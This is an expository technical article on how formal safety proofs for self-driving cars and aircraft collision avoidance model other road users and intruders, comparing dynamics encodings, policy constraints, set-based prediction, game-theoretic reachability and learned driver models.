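# Modelling Other Agents in Safety Verification: Environment Dynamics or Policy Constraints

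## What a safety proof consists of and where other agents enter it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers use it routinely on computer chips and software, and researchers have extended it to driverless cars, mobile robots and aircraft. For a vehicle, the requirement is usually that it never collides with anything. Whether it collides depends partly on what other drivers, pedestrians and machines do, so the proof must include some statement about their behaviour. The agent whose safety is in question is called the *ego agent*, or in driving the *ego vehicle*.

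Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car on a single-lane road. The gap it needs depends on how hard the front car may brake, so its engineers write down the sentence "the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s²" (an illustrative figure). From 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 56 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 45 metres, and the ego vehicle has 11 metres less room than its engineers counted on. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of formal driving rules that rests on a limit of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They leave the limit's value open and acknowledge that a front car may be physically able to exceed it, in which case their proof fails and a crash may follow.

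The engineers could write the sentence into the equations that describe how the front car moves, beside the law that speed is the rate of change of position, or they could put it in a list of rules that drivers ought to obey. The finished proof covers different things in the two cases, and explaining why requires some vocabulary.

### The parts of a proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be proved. The output is yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails.

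In a model of moving agents, the *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant, such as the position and speed of each car. The *dynamics* are the part of the model that determines which motions can follow from the state and the agents' actions. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The *safety property* is a condition that must hold at every moment, for instance that the gap between the cars stays above zero. A *trajectory* is one complete history of states. A safety proof shows that every trajectory the model allows, from any permitted starting state, satisfies the safety property. It covers infinitely many trajectories at once, whereas a simulation checks them one at a time.

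Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, write such claims in a logic designed for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their claims have this form:

`init → [(env; ctrl; plant)*] guarantee`

Here `env` sets whatever the ego controller does not choose, `ctrl` is the controller's decision, and `plant` is the physical motion that follows until the next decision. The star means this cycle repeats any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the whole formula means that if the starting condition `init` holds, the guarantee holds after every run of the cycle.

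### Proving safety for all time

A trajectory may go on indefinitely, so nobody can check it moment by moment. The standard solution is to find an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

Selvaraj and colleagues consider a car that must be at rest by the time it reaches a critical position, such as a stop line or a fixed obstacle. The software's nominal controller proposes an acceleration of at most A, and its safety controller either accepts the proposal or overrides it with full braking at rate b. At most T seconds pass between decisions.

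It is tempting to use the safety property itself as the invariant: the car has not yet run past the line. This fails, because a car one metre short of the line at 20 m/s satisfies the condition and is about to break it. Roboticists call states from which a crash can no longer be avoided inevitable collision states. Which states are of this kind depends on the model, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists what has to be specified first: the dynamics, the limits of the actuators, the shape of the obstacles and the assumed disturbances. The invariant has to keep the car out of such states as well. Writing d for the distance left and v for the speed, the one that works is

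d ≥ v²/(2b)

The right-hand side is the car's braking distance, so the condition is that the car still has room to stop.

The proof then has three obligations. The condition must hold at the start, which here is part of `init`. It must imply the requirement, and it does: at or beyond the line d is zero or negative, so v² cannot be positive and the car is at rest. The remaining obligation, that each cycle preserves the condition, takes the real work. While the car brakes at rate b, the distance left and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the inequality survives. If the safety controller accepts the proposal, the car may in the worst case accelerate at A for the full T seconds. The controller therefore accepts only when

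d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the last is the braking distance from the new, higher speed. When the interval ends, the remaining distance is at least this braking distance, so the invariant still holds.

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If A is 2 m/s² and T is half a second, the threshold for accepting the proposal is about 54 metres. At 50 metres from the line the car could still stop in time, but the safety controller must brake at once, because another half second of acceleration could leave the car with under 40 metres when it needs 44.

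By induction, the result holds after any number of cycles. Selvaraj and colleagues checked the argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem-proving program. Because b, A and T are symbols, one proof covers every car that fits the model. The argument uses nothing about the nominal controller except its bounds, so that controller could be a neural network or anything else. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses an invariant of the same form for a robot that drives along curves in the plane.

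### Leaving behaviour open

The modeller can treat other agents the same way, by fixing bounds on their behaviour and leaving the choice within those bounds open. A model is *nondeterministic* when it permits several next steps without assigning them probabilities. In the logic above, the modeller assigns a variable an arbitrary value and then tests it, as in `a := *; ?(−5 ≤ a ≤ 2)`, which lets an acceleration a take any value from −5 to 2. The proof excludes runs that fail the test instead of counting them as violations, and much of what follows depends on this.

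Mitsch and colleagues model a moving obstacle that may pick any velocity in any direction at every cycle, up to a maximum speed V. The model deliberately allows motion that no pedestrian could manage, such as reversing direction at full speed several times a second. Seshia and colleagues explain that the environment model in classical verification is typically an *over-approximation*, which may contain more behaviours than are really possible. If every trajectory in this larger set is safe, so is every trajectory that can really occur, and the modeller doesn't need a theory of how pedestrians decide where to go.

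The drawback is that the verifier may report crashes that could never happen. Seshia and colleagues regard this as usually acceptable for device drivers and the protocols that keep computer memories consistent. They expect so many false alarms for a car in rush-hour traffic that verification becomes useless in practice, and they doubt that anyone could list all the variables that matter. A design that passes the proof may also be *conservative*, meaning safe under the model but more restrictive than real behaviour requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the front car's braking has no limit and their formula requires the same gap as behind a stationary car. At 30 m/s, this gap is 56 metres longer than the one required with a braking limit of 8 m/s², and they conclude that traffic could not flow normally.

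An over-approximation must also include the real behaviour, so a braking bound of 8 m/s² is wrong if some cars brake at 10 m/s². A theorem prover will not detect this error because, as Mitsch and colleagues put it, formal verification can show that a model has no bugs but not that it is realistic.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A safety proof must assume something about other agents, because no controller can guarantee safety if they can do anything. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. In the stopping example, an unrestricted environment could place the critical position one metre ahead of a car doing 20 m/s. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian let the position change at every cycle, provided that enough braking room remains. This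 assumption is the invariant itself, now imposed on the environment. It is slightly odd because it depends on the ego vehicle's own speed, and assumptions of this kind are one source of proofs that succeed for the wrong reason.

The difficulty also arises in ordinary traffic, even when nothing appears suddenly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane road. It cannot guarantee that no other car will hit it, and forbidding such situations would mean leaving it in the parking lot. The researchers instead draw on the legal duty of care, under which a driver makes reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do.

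Stopping does not guarantee safety either, because another vehicle can ram a robot that has stopped in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use a weaker safety property. In the basic version for moving obstacles, the robot must never be in a collision while it is moving. This lets them assume very little about obstacles, but they still need the speed limit V, because an obstacle of unlimited speed could reach the robot before it had time to stop.

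### Two places for the assumption

A statement that limits what other agents do, such as the 8 m/s² sentence, is a *behavioural assumption*. Under a *dynamics encoding*, the modeller writes this assumption into the dynamics, so that the model contains no motion that violates it. The line `a := *; ?(a ≥ −8)` does this for the front car's acceleration a. The model then has no trajectory in which the front car brakes at 9 m/s², so the proof does not cover that case. Assumptions can be much stronger than a bound. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026), which describes a logic and a checking tool for traffic scenes, includes a "static car assumption" under which a named car stays in one place for the whole run. The paper's stated reasons for motion assumptions are greater realism and a smaller search space for the tool.

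Under a *policy-constraint encoding*, the modeller states the expected behaviour as a rule for agents' policies, and the model still contains motions in which another agent breaks the rule. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) restates RSS in this form. Its dynamics allow any history of car positions in which speeds and accelerations are always defined and no car reverses. The braking limit appears only in a separate definition of what it means to follow the policy, so a history in which the front car brakes at 12 m/s² remains in the model and counts as a breach.

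### Whom a policy constraint binds

"Policy constraint" is ambiguous because the rule may bind only the ego agent or every agent on the road. A rule that binds only the ego agent is a design requirement, and the engineers who write the agent's software can prove that it complies. If the rule binds every agent, it is also an assumption that the other agents will comply, which the engineers do not control.

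RSS contains both. When the gap to the car ahead becomes dangerously short, the ego vehicle must, after a set reaction time, brake at no less than a set rate. If it does, it will not hit the car ahead, as long as that car stays within its braking limit and does not reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that there will be no accidents if all road users keep to the assumptions and respond in the same way, a result they call "utopia".

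Roohi and colleagues treat these claims separately. One of their challenge problems is to prove or disprove that no collision occurs when every car follows the policy all the time. Another, without that condition, is to determine whether every accident has at least one responsible party. They also give a theorem that a car following the policy is never held responsible. This follows directly from their definition of responsibility and establishes little about collisions, since a policy that prevented no collisions and assigned no responsibility would also satisfy it.

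Their text also shows how easy it is to misstate which agent a limit binds. The limit on the front car's braking is part of the definition of the *rear* car following the policy. Read literally, this means that the rear car stops complying when the front car brakes too hard, and could then be held responsible for the crash. That can hardly be the intention, since under RSS the rear car is entitled to rely on the limit.

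### Questions to put to any proof

Three questions can be put to any safety proof that involves other agents:

- **Which motions does it cover?** With the 8 m/s² limit in the dynamics, the answer is those in which the front car brakes at 8 or less. With the limit in the rules, the model also contains harder braking, and one has to look at whether the theorem concerns all of its motions or only those in which everyone complies.
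- **What follows when an assumption fails?** The guarantee against collision may lapse altogether, or some weaker conclusion may survive, for example that the ego vehicle broke no rule.
- **Who is responsible for making the assumption true?** The ego vehicle's maker can answer for its brakes but not for those of the car in front, whose exact braking ability the ego vehicle cannot know. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, so that they become assumptions every driver may make about others. Seshia and colleagues would have the system itself check during operation that its assumptions still hold.

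## Other agents as bounded or adversarial motion in the dynamics

The car-following example needed only one bound on the other vehicle's behaviour because the front car could only speed up or slow down in its lane. A car that changes lanes or turns across a junction meets vehicles that can also steer, so it must account for which parts of the road they could occupy at each moment.

### Where another vehicle could be

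Planning software often predicts one or a few futures for each nearby vehicle, or assigns probabilities to many. Any of these methods can miss the motion that occurs. *Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles with Safety Guarantees* (Breşug, 2021) attributes one of the first accidents caused by a self-driving Google car to a misjudgement of another road user's behaviour, which the trained test driver on board had not foreseen either.

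*Set-based prediction* computes every position that another vehicle could reach within stated limits. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. They guarantee the ego vehicle's safety only if other vehicles behave as modelled and the area it covers never overlaps the area that any of them could cover at the same time.

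The computation starts from a bound on acceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate in any direction at no more than 8 m/s². Without accelerating, it would be 20t metres further on after t seconds. Acceleration can shift it from that point by at most ½ · 8 · t² = 4t² metres, so its possible positions fill a disc of that radius centred on that point. The radius is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three.

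A vehicle's *reachable set* is the set of all states it could be in at a given time, and its predicted *occupancy* is the area its body could cover in those states. Althoff and Magdici note in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that nobody can compute these sets exactly for realistic vehicles, so they compute over-approximations. They also enlarge the sets to allow for errors in the other vehicle's measured position, speed and size.

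Combining several simple models can keep the sets from becoming needlessly large. The disc does not depend on the road layout. Another model omits limits on cornering and bounds only how far the car could get along its lane by the shortest path. If each set is certain to contain the car, their overlap is certain to contain it too. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, state this as a lemma and combine several models in this way.

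The last step is to compare these sets with the ego vehicle's plan. A collision could happen between two checked instants, so Althoff and Magdici check whole time intervals, of half a second to begin with. Writing E(I) for the area that the ego vehicle covers during interval I, and O(I) for the area that another vehicle could cover, the plan passes if

E(I) ∩ O(I) = ∅ for every interval I and every other vehicle.

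If two areas overlap, the software halves the interval and checks again, because a long interval lumps together positions that the vehicles would occupy at different moments.

Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, used a theorem prover to show that a prediction method of this kind is correct, including how the computer rounds numbers. The proof rules out mistakes in the geometry and arithmetic, but the 8 m/s² figure is still an assumption.

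### Removing what traffic rules forbid

After three seconds the disc is 72 metres across and blocks most of the road. The car could reach much of it only by leaving the carriageway, reversing or speeding. The disc stretches from 24 to 96 metres ahead of the car's starting point. Full braking would stop the car at 25 metres, so it must be at least that far along if it doesn't reverse. If it also keeps to a speed limit of 25 m/s (90 km/h), it can travel at most about 73 metres.

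Koschi and Althoff write such restrictions as separate constraints, based on the international convention on road traffic. These constraints cover the lanes a vehicle may use, its direction of travel, its speed and its priority at junctions. In areas hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors, they add "phantom" road users that might be there and predict their motion in the same way.

A traffic rule used this way in the proof is part of the dynamics. When the priority constraint is active, the model excludes motions in which an oncoming driver runs a red light, just as it excludes motions in which that driver's car accelerates at 20 m/s².

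Engineers can, however, switch each constraint off. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a set-based prediction tool, drops an assumption about a particular road user as soon as it detects a violation. That road user's predicted occupancy then grows, leaving the ego vehicle less room. But by then the ego vehicle is already following a plan verified against the smaller set. The proof therefore establishes only that its later plans will allow for more such behaviour, not that it can still avoid a driver who has just broken a rule.

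### Keeping an emergency manoeuvre ready

Because the sets grow so quickly, a complete overtaking plan would rarely pass the check. Althoff and Magdici therefore verify only a short stretch at a time. An ordinary planner looks several seconds ahead, relying on what other drivers will probably do. The proof concerns the first part of that plan, followed by an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill on the shoulder or a safe distance behind another vehicle. The procedure repeats throughout the drive:

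1. The car is following a trajectory that has passed the check and ends with an emergency manoeuvre.
2. New sensor data arrive, and the software recomputes where other road users could be.
3. The planner proposes new trajectories, each made of a short stretch of the desired route and a new emergency manoeuvre. They branch off the old trajectory far enough ahead for the check to finish before the car gets there.
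4. If a proposal passes, the car switches to it at the branching point. Otherwise the car stays on its old trajectory and, unless a later proposal passes in time, carries out the emergency manoeuvre.

This is a proof by invariant, in which every cycle preserves the condition that the car is on a verified trajectory ending in a safe state. Old trajectories stay valid as new data arrive, because another vehicle that keeps to its limits stays inside the set the software predicted for it earlier. As in the stopping example, the argument does not depend on the quality of the ordinary planner. A bad planner would cause more emergency manoeuvres, but it could not make the car follow an unverified trajectory.

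The procedure also requires a safe state to remain safe, but a car standing on the shoulder can still be hit. Althoff and Magdici count an ego vehicle stopped there as safe for all time because it would not be accountable for such a collision. Their proof therefore does not rule out all collisions.

Computing time also matters, because a check that finishes too late triggers an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with coarse, oversized sets that give a quick answer, then refine them if time remains. Breşug uses a binary search between a lower and an upper limit to calculate how long the car can follow its desired route before it must begin the emergency manoeuvre.

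### Tests against real and simulated traffic

The guarantee fails if a real vehicle leaves its predicted set, so the researchers tested whether this could happen. Breşug, who earlier published as Magdici, compared the predictions with a much more detailed vehicle model. A search program built a tree of random manoeuvres in that model and checked whether any left the predicted area. She also predicted the occupancy of vehicles recorded on a stretch of US Highway 101, and the predicted sets enclosed the recorded trajectories. Althoff and Magdici report that they could not find any behaviour outside the prediction.

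This is good evidence that the bounds are wide enough for ordinary motorway driving. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, which are rare in recordings of normal traffic and are when drivers come closest to the limits. A prediction that covered the whole road would also pass every test of enclosure. The sets must therefore also be small enough to leave the vehicle room to drive, which only a test with a planner can show.

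Koschi and Althoff ran such a test with a BMW 7 Series in real traffic. Their prediction was fast enough for the car to replan 50 times a second. They report that the prediction was robust in these experiments even when other road users broke traffic rules.

### Legal safety

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) combines rule-based prediction with fallback manoeuvres to guarantee *legal safety*. A vehicle is legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The researchers demonstrate the method in critical urban situations and present it as a layer that engineers can add to existing planners.

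The mathematical result is that the ego vehicle will not drive into anyone who stays within their predicted set. If a collision occurs before the ego vehicle has reached a safe state, someone must have left their set. Concluding that the ego vehicle did not cause the collision requires the further premise that anyone who leaves their set has broken a traffic rule.

That premise is doubtful for physical bounds. Breşug quotes the German road traffic regulation, which requires a driver to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. The regulation gives no maximum braking rate. If the software assumes 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the front car has left its predicted set without breaking this rule, and the ego vehicle has followed too closely. Koschi and Althoff acknowledge more generally that if others behave differently than predicted,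 a collision for which the autonomous vehicle is responsible may be unavoidable. For a legal safety claim, the predicted sets must therefore contain all lawful behaviour, including unusually hard braking.

Koschi and Althoff also answer the objection that other people's behaviour should not be restricted at all. They take their restrictions from the law, and they think a guarantee that rests on legal assumptions is better than no guarantee, which is all they believe most probabilistic methods give. They add that no collisions would occur if every road user were legally safe, which is close to the "utopia" result in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

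### When an open choice becomes an opponent

Set-based prediction assumes the other driver may do anything within given limits and requires the plan to be safe in every case. Game theory treats the other driver as an opponent trying to cause a crash. For a fixed ego controller, the two descriptions lead to the same proof, although the game-theoretic one sounds more pessimistic.

If the gap between the cars stays above the required minimum throughout a run whatever the other driver does, no opponent can bring it below. Conversely, if the cleverest opponent cannot bring it below the minimum, neither can a careless or unlucky driver. An opponent who watches the ego vehicle and reacts has no advantage. When the controller is fixed and deterministic, every reaction produces some particular sequence of accelerations, and the proof already covers all permitted sequences.

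The descriptions come apart when the engineers still have to find a controller. They are then trying to establish that

∃ ego strategy ∀ opponent moves: no collision.

In words, there is a strategy for the ego vehicle that avoids a collision whatever the opponent does. Swapping the quantifiers gives a weaker statement:

∀ opponent moves ∃ ego response: no collision.

Suppose two vehicles approach head-on, each must swerve once to the north or south side of the road, and they collide if both swerve to the same side. The weaker statement is true because there is a safe response to each choice by the other driver. But if both must choose at the same moment, neither side is safe whatever the other driver does, so the stronger statement is false. A proof of the weaker statement would therefore certify a car that needs advance information about the other driver's choice to avoid a collision.

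A strategy, like a real driver, can respond to whatever has happened so far instead of committing to every action in advance. Modellers must also decide which player sees the other's current move before choosing its own. They usually give that advantage to the opponent, so that the guarantee does not depend on the ego vehicle having it.

### The value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the safe states and a strategy that keeps the ego vehicle in them. *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahati, Gibson and Bayen, 2021) applies it to an automated car driving between two human-driven cars in one lane.

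They begin with a function l that gives each state z a safety margin, for instance the smaller of the two gaps. Each starting state then gets a value:

V(z) = inf_d sup_u inf_{t ≥ 0} l(ξ(t))

Here ξ is the trajectory that starts at z, u is the ego vehicle's acceleration over time, and d stands for the strategies of the other two drivers. The innermost term is the smallest margin on the trajectory, which the ego vehicle tries to maximise (sup) and the other drivers try to minimise (inf). If V(z) is positive, the ego vehicle can keep the margin positive forever, however the others drive within their bounds. The value function generalises the braking-distance invariant of the stopping example to situations where nobody can guess the formula.

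Although the equation puts the opponents' choice first, the ego vehicle doesn't know their plans in advance. Bahati and colleagues explain in a footnote that d stands for strategies that react to the ego vehicle's action without knowledge of its future actions, which gives the opponents the advantage. That advantage makes no difference in this model, because each car's acceleration enters the equations as a separate term, so the best action for one driver at any instant doesn't depend on what the others are doing at that instant.

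A computer finds V by working backwards in time over a grid of states. The gradient of V also gives the strategy, which for the ego vehicle is always full acceleration or full braking, depending on which neighbour is the greater threat. The drawback is the amount of computing, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the three cars in a single lane already need four.

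Bahati and colleagues found a region of safe states when the front car was the only opponent. No safe states remained after they added the car behind, with accelerations of up to 1.5 in either direction for each human driver and up to 2 for the ego vehicle.

The ego vehicle's superior acceleration cannot prevent a crash, because the total free space between the front and rear cars changes at a rate that depends only on those two cars. Suppose all three start at the same speed with 60 metres of free space in total, and assume the accelerations are in m/s². If the front car brakes and the rear car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² each, the space shrinks by 1.5t² metres and is gone in a little over six seconds. Starting further apart only postpones the crash. The model contains only relative speeds, so it would let the front car brake through a standstill into reverse. Forbidding that would not prevent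 the crash, because the rear car could still ram the other two after they had stopped.

### Aircraft with an intruder that manoeuvres

Game-based proofs have gone further in aviation. ACAS X is a collision avoidance system developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to TCAS. It advises the pilot of the ego aircraft, called the *ownship*, to climb or descend at a certain rate when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes too close. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

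Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, list equally restrictive assumptions in related work. One analysis assumed that the intruder moves randomly, another required the intruder's full sequence of manoeuvres to be known in advance, and a study of TCAS assumed that two equipped aircraft would end up with opposite instructions. In practice, two pilots who both want to avoid a collision may choose conflicting manoeuvres. In 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen even though their TCAS units had issued instructions.

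Cleaveland and colleagues write the encounter in differential game logic, an extension of the logic from the previous section. In simplified form, their claims look like this:

`init → [(advisory; (own)ᵈ; (intruder; motion)*)*] no near collision`

The square brackets require safety after every choice not marked by the superscript d. The d marks a choice as the ownship pilot's, and one safe option is enough there. The intruder's choices are unmarked, so the proof must cover them all. The opponent also chooses the advisory, because the theorem must cover every advisory that meets the stated safety condition. If the pilot chose it, the theorem would show only that some advisory is safe.

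In the first model with a manoeuvring intruder, the intruder may vary its vertical acceleration freely up to a limit c. ACAS X measures the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the ownship's pilot has to choose an acceleration and hold it while the intruder varies its own. Suppose the advisory is to climb, and an acceleration of a would be enough against an intruder flying straight. The winning strategy is to accelerate upwards at a + c, which keeps the ownship's upward acceleration relative to the intruder at a or more, whatever the intruder does. Once the ownship reaches the advised climb rate relative to the intruder, an acceleration of c is enough to maintain it. The condition for a safe advisory, written in relative positions and speeds, is therefore the same as for an intruder flying straight.

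The regulator assumes that pilots respond to most advisories with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 2.5 m/s². If the intruder can accelerate at 1 m/s², the winning strategy requires about 3.5 m/s². The theorem guarantees that a suitable manoeuvre exists, but a pilot who gives only the standard response does not perform it.

A separate model lets the intruder vary the horizontal closing speed between zero and a maximum, but not turn around and chase the ownship. The ownship keeps its original strategy, but an advisory now counts as safe only if it works at every closing speed in that range.

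These models require each advisory to be safe for ever without later correction. Such a system would issue strong advisories early and often, and pilots might learn to ignore them. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore also accept an advisory if it is safe for a limited time and some follow-up advisory will then be safe for ever. The follow-up advisory plays the same role as the emergency manoeuvre in the fail-safe planner for cars. In these models, the intruder's acceleration stays within an estimate that the ownship picks. The checked strategy sets this estimate to the worst case, c. The guarantee depends on this choice because a lower estimate would leave the harder manoeuvres out of the model.

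The researchers checked all seven proofs in KeYmaera X:

| How long each advisory must be safe | What the intruder may do | Proof steps | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | Fly straight | 163 | 18 s |
| For ever | Change vertical speed | 196 | 35 s |
| For ever | Change closing speed | 242 | 35 s |
| For a limited time | Fly straight | 540 | 112 s |
| For a limited time | Change vertical speed | 724 | 319 s |
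| Until a safe follow-up | Fly straight | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| Until a safe follow-up | Change vertical speed | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

Adding follow-up advisories lengthened the proofs far more than adding a manoeuvring intruder did. Cleaveland and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these lengths, because proof length depends partly on how the writers design the proof.

The result depends on the ownship being more manoeuvrable than the intruder, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. None of the models lets the intruder manoeuvre vertically and horizontally in the same encounter. The theorems also don't show that ACAS X always issues advisories that meet the safety condition. The system chooses advisories from a table with more than 29 million regions, which produces at least half a trillion cases, and the researchers consider direct verification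 infeasible.

### The cost of assuming the worst

Conservative models have especially serious drawbacks where the ego vehicle cannot see. *Don't double it* (2026), a paper on predicting hidden road users, describes early methods that assumed an infinitely long vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction at maximum speed. Cars that plan for this can stop permanently in dense traffic, and can be dangerous because other drivers struggle to predict what they will do.

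Excessive caution can do harm in an emergency too. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) discusses a car that is very close to an unavoidable collision but still has room to escape. If its software wrongly classifies the crash as unavoidable, the car may start preparing for impact instead of steering away.

Some of this conservatism comes from approximation, and better computation, such as halving time intervals or refining coarse sets, can remove it without any new assumption about drivers. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* describes a method that also reduces conservatism, using the ego vehicle's past observations to rule out hidden vehicles that could not have reached their supposed positions unnoticed. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*,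 shrink the predicted sets by accounting for how vehicles constrain one another.

None of this helps the car between two hostile neighbours, because every crash in that model really does follow from the permitted accelerations. The modeller has to rule out some of the neighbours' behaviour. Weng, Rao and colleagues (2020) assume in *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* that at most one of the surrounding road users is uncooperative and that all the others will help to avoid a collision. The ego vehicle doesn't know which one is uncooperative, so the software treats each neighbour in turn as the opponent and keeps the worst result. This reduces a many-player game to a series of two-player games.

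Weng and colleagues tested the assumption on an ego vehicle boxed in by four others. They varied its speed, heading and position to produce 2,079 situations and looked one second ahead, counting any approach to within two metres as a collision. They classed 571 situations, about 27 per cent, as unsafe. The car on the left was the main threat in 330 of these, the one behind in 140 and the one in front in 101. The figure for the left is high because the ego vehicle's heading deviated only to that side in the test. When the ego vehicle matched the others' heading and their speed of 25 m/s, it was safe in every position tested.

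The method is therefore far less pessimistic than a model in which all four neighbours attack at once, but part of the difference comes from the order of moves. The calculation finds the opponent's most dangerous one-second plan assuming that the ego vehicle will answer with its best plan, so the ego vehicle's response can depend on everything the opponent will do in that second. As in the swerving example, a situation can pass this kind of test even if no plan chosen beforehand would be safe.

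The assumption about cooperation can also fail in a common kind of crash. Weng and colleagues assume that if the front car brakes abruptly, the driver behind the ego vehicle will brake too, but a driver who is following too closely or not paying attention will not. The crash need not involve two drivers who happen to be hostile at the same time, because the front car's braking is what makes the rear driver's failure to brake dangerous.

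Bahati and colleagues instead restrict the driver behind by replacing free acceleration with a standard car-following model, in which the driver responds to the gap and the speed difference. The opponent controls only the reaction time, up to a maximum. Safe states then reappear, although the front car is as adversarial as before. These states are safe only if the person behind responds to the gap as the model describes, and Bahati and colleagues acknowledge that such a model will sometimes fail to capture how people drive. They describe the study as work in progress.

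## Other agents as behavioural and learned models

When Bahati and colleagues replaced the rear driver's free choice of acceleration with a car-following model, they changed what their analysis could establish. Instead of limiting what a driver could do, a *behavioural model* gives what the driver will do in each situation, or how likely each action is. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write such a model in a general form:

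y′ = f(y, x, u, ν)

Here y is the other agents' current state and y′ their state one step later, x and u are the ego agent's state and action, and ν is a random term that represents the others' intentions.

This is still a dynamics encoding, but the dynamics now include the other driver's policy and so allow only the motions that policy produces. Because x and u appear in the equation, the ego vehicle can also influence what the others do, and its planner can use that influence.

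### Driver models written by hand

The simplest behavioural models are short lists of rules. Li (2021), in *Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, gives one for a motorway driver. If the car ahead is within 21 metres and getting closer, the driver brakes at 5 m/s². If it is within 21 metres at a steady distance, or between 21 and 42 metres away and getting closer, the driver brakes at 2.5 m/s². Otherwise the driver keeps the same speed and lane.

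Anyone who reads these rules can see what they omit. The driver never accelerates or changes lanes, so an ego vehicle that passes every test among such drivers may still fail to handle a car that pulls out in front of it.

Rules of the road can also shape a behavioural model. Li models each pair of vehicles at a junction as a leader, which has right of way, and a follower. Each vehicle then chooses the best actions for its role. Unlike Koschi and Althoff's priority constraint, this model does not exclude every crash in which a vehicle fails to yield. In simulations of six such vehicles at a four-way junction, 1 per cent of runs ended in a collision and 2 per cent in deadlock.

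### Level-k models

Real drivers also anticipate one another. *Level-k* models, which come from experimental economics, represent this as a fixed number of reasoning steps. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule, such as the braking rule above. A level-1 driver chooses the best response assuming everyone else is level-0, and a level-2 driver does the same assuming everyone else is level-1.

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) built a three-lane motorway simulator from such drivers. They produced each level by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. To train a level-1 driver, they filled the road with level-0 cars and rewarded the learner for avoiding conflicts, driving fast, keeping its distance and making few manoeuvres. Avoiding conflicts had by far the greatest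 weight. They then trained a level-2 driver among level-1 cars, and stopped there because experiments rarely find people who reason at level 3.

They adapted two ego policies from earlier research to the simulator and tested them. One is a decision tree that compares 49 two-step plans, assuming all other cars will keep their speed and lane. The other treats driving as a game in which the ego vehicle moves first and prepares for the worst responses from the two cars behind it. For each traffic density, they ran 10,000 simulations of 200 seconds and counted the runs in which another car entered the ego vehicle's safe zone, a 6-by-2-metre rectangle.

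In traffic made up entirely of level-0 cars, neither policy had any violations. In a mixture of 10 per cent level-0, 60 per cent level-1 and 30 per cent level-2 drivers, with 20 cars on the road, the decision tree had a violation in 31.8 per cent of runs. Adjusting two of its settings reduced this to 27.5 per cent. The game-based policy did worse than the decision tree.

Many violations occurred when the ego vehicle and another car moved into the same lane at the same time. Level-0 cars never change lanes, so the decision tree's assumption about its neighbours was nearly correct in the first test. The game-based policy was cautious only about the cars behind, but the conflicts often involved cars ahead or alongside.

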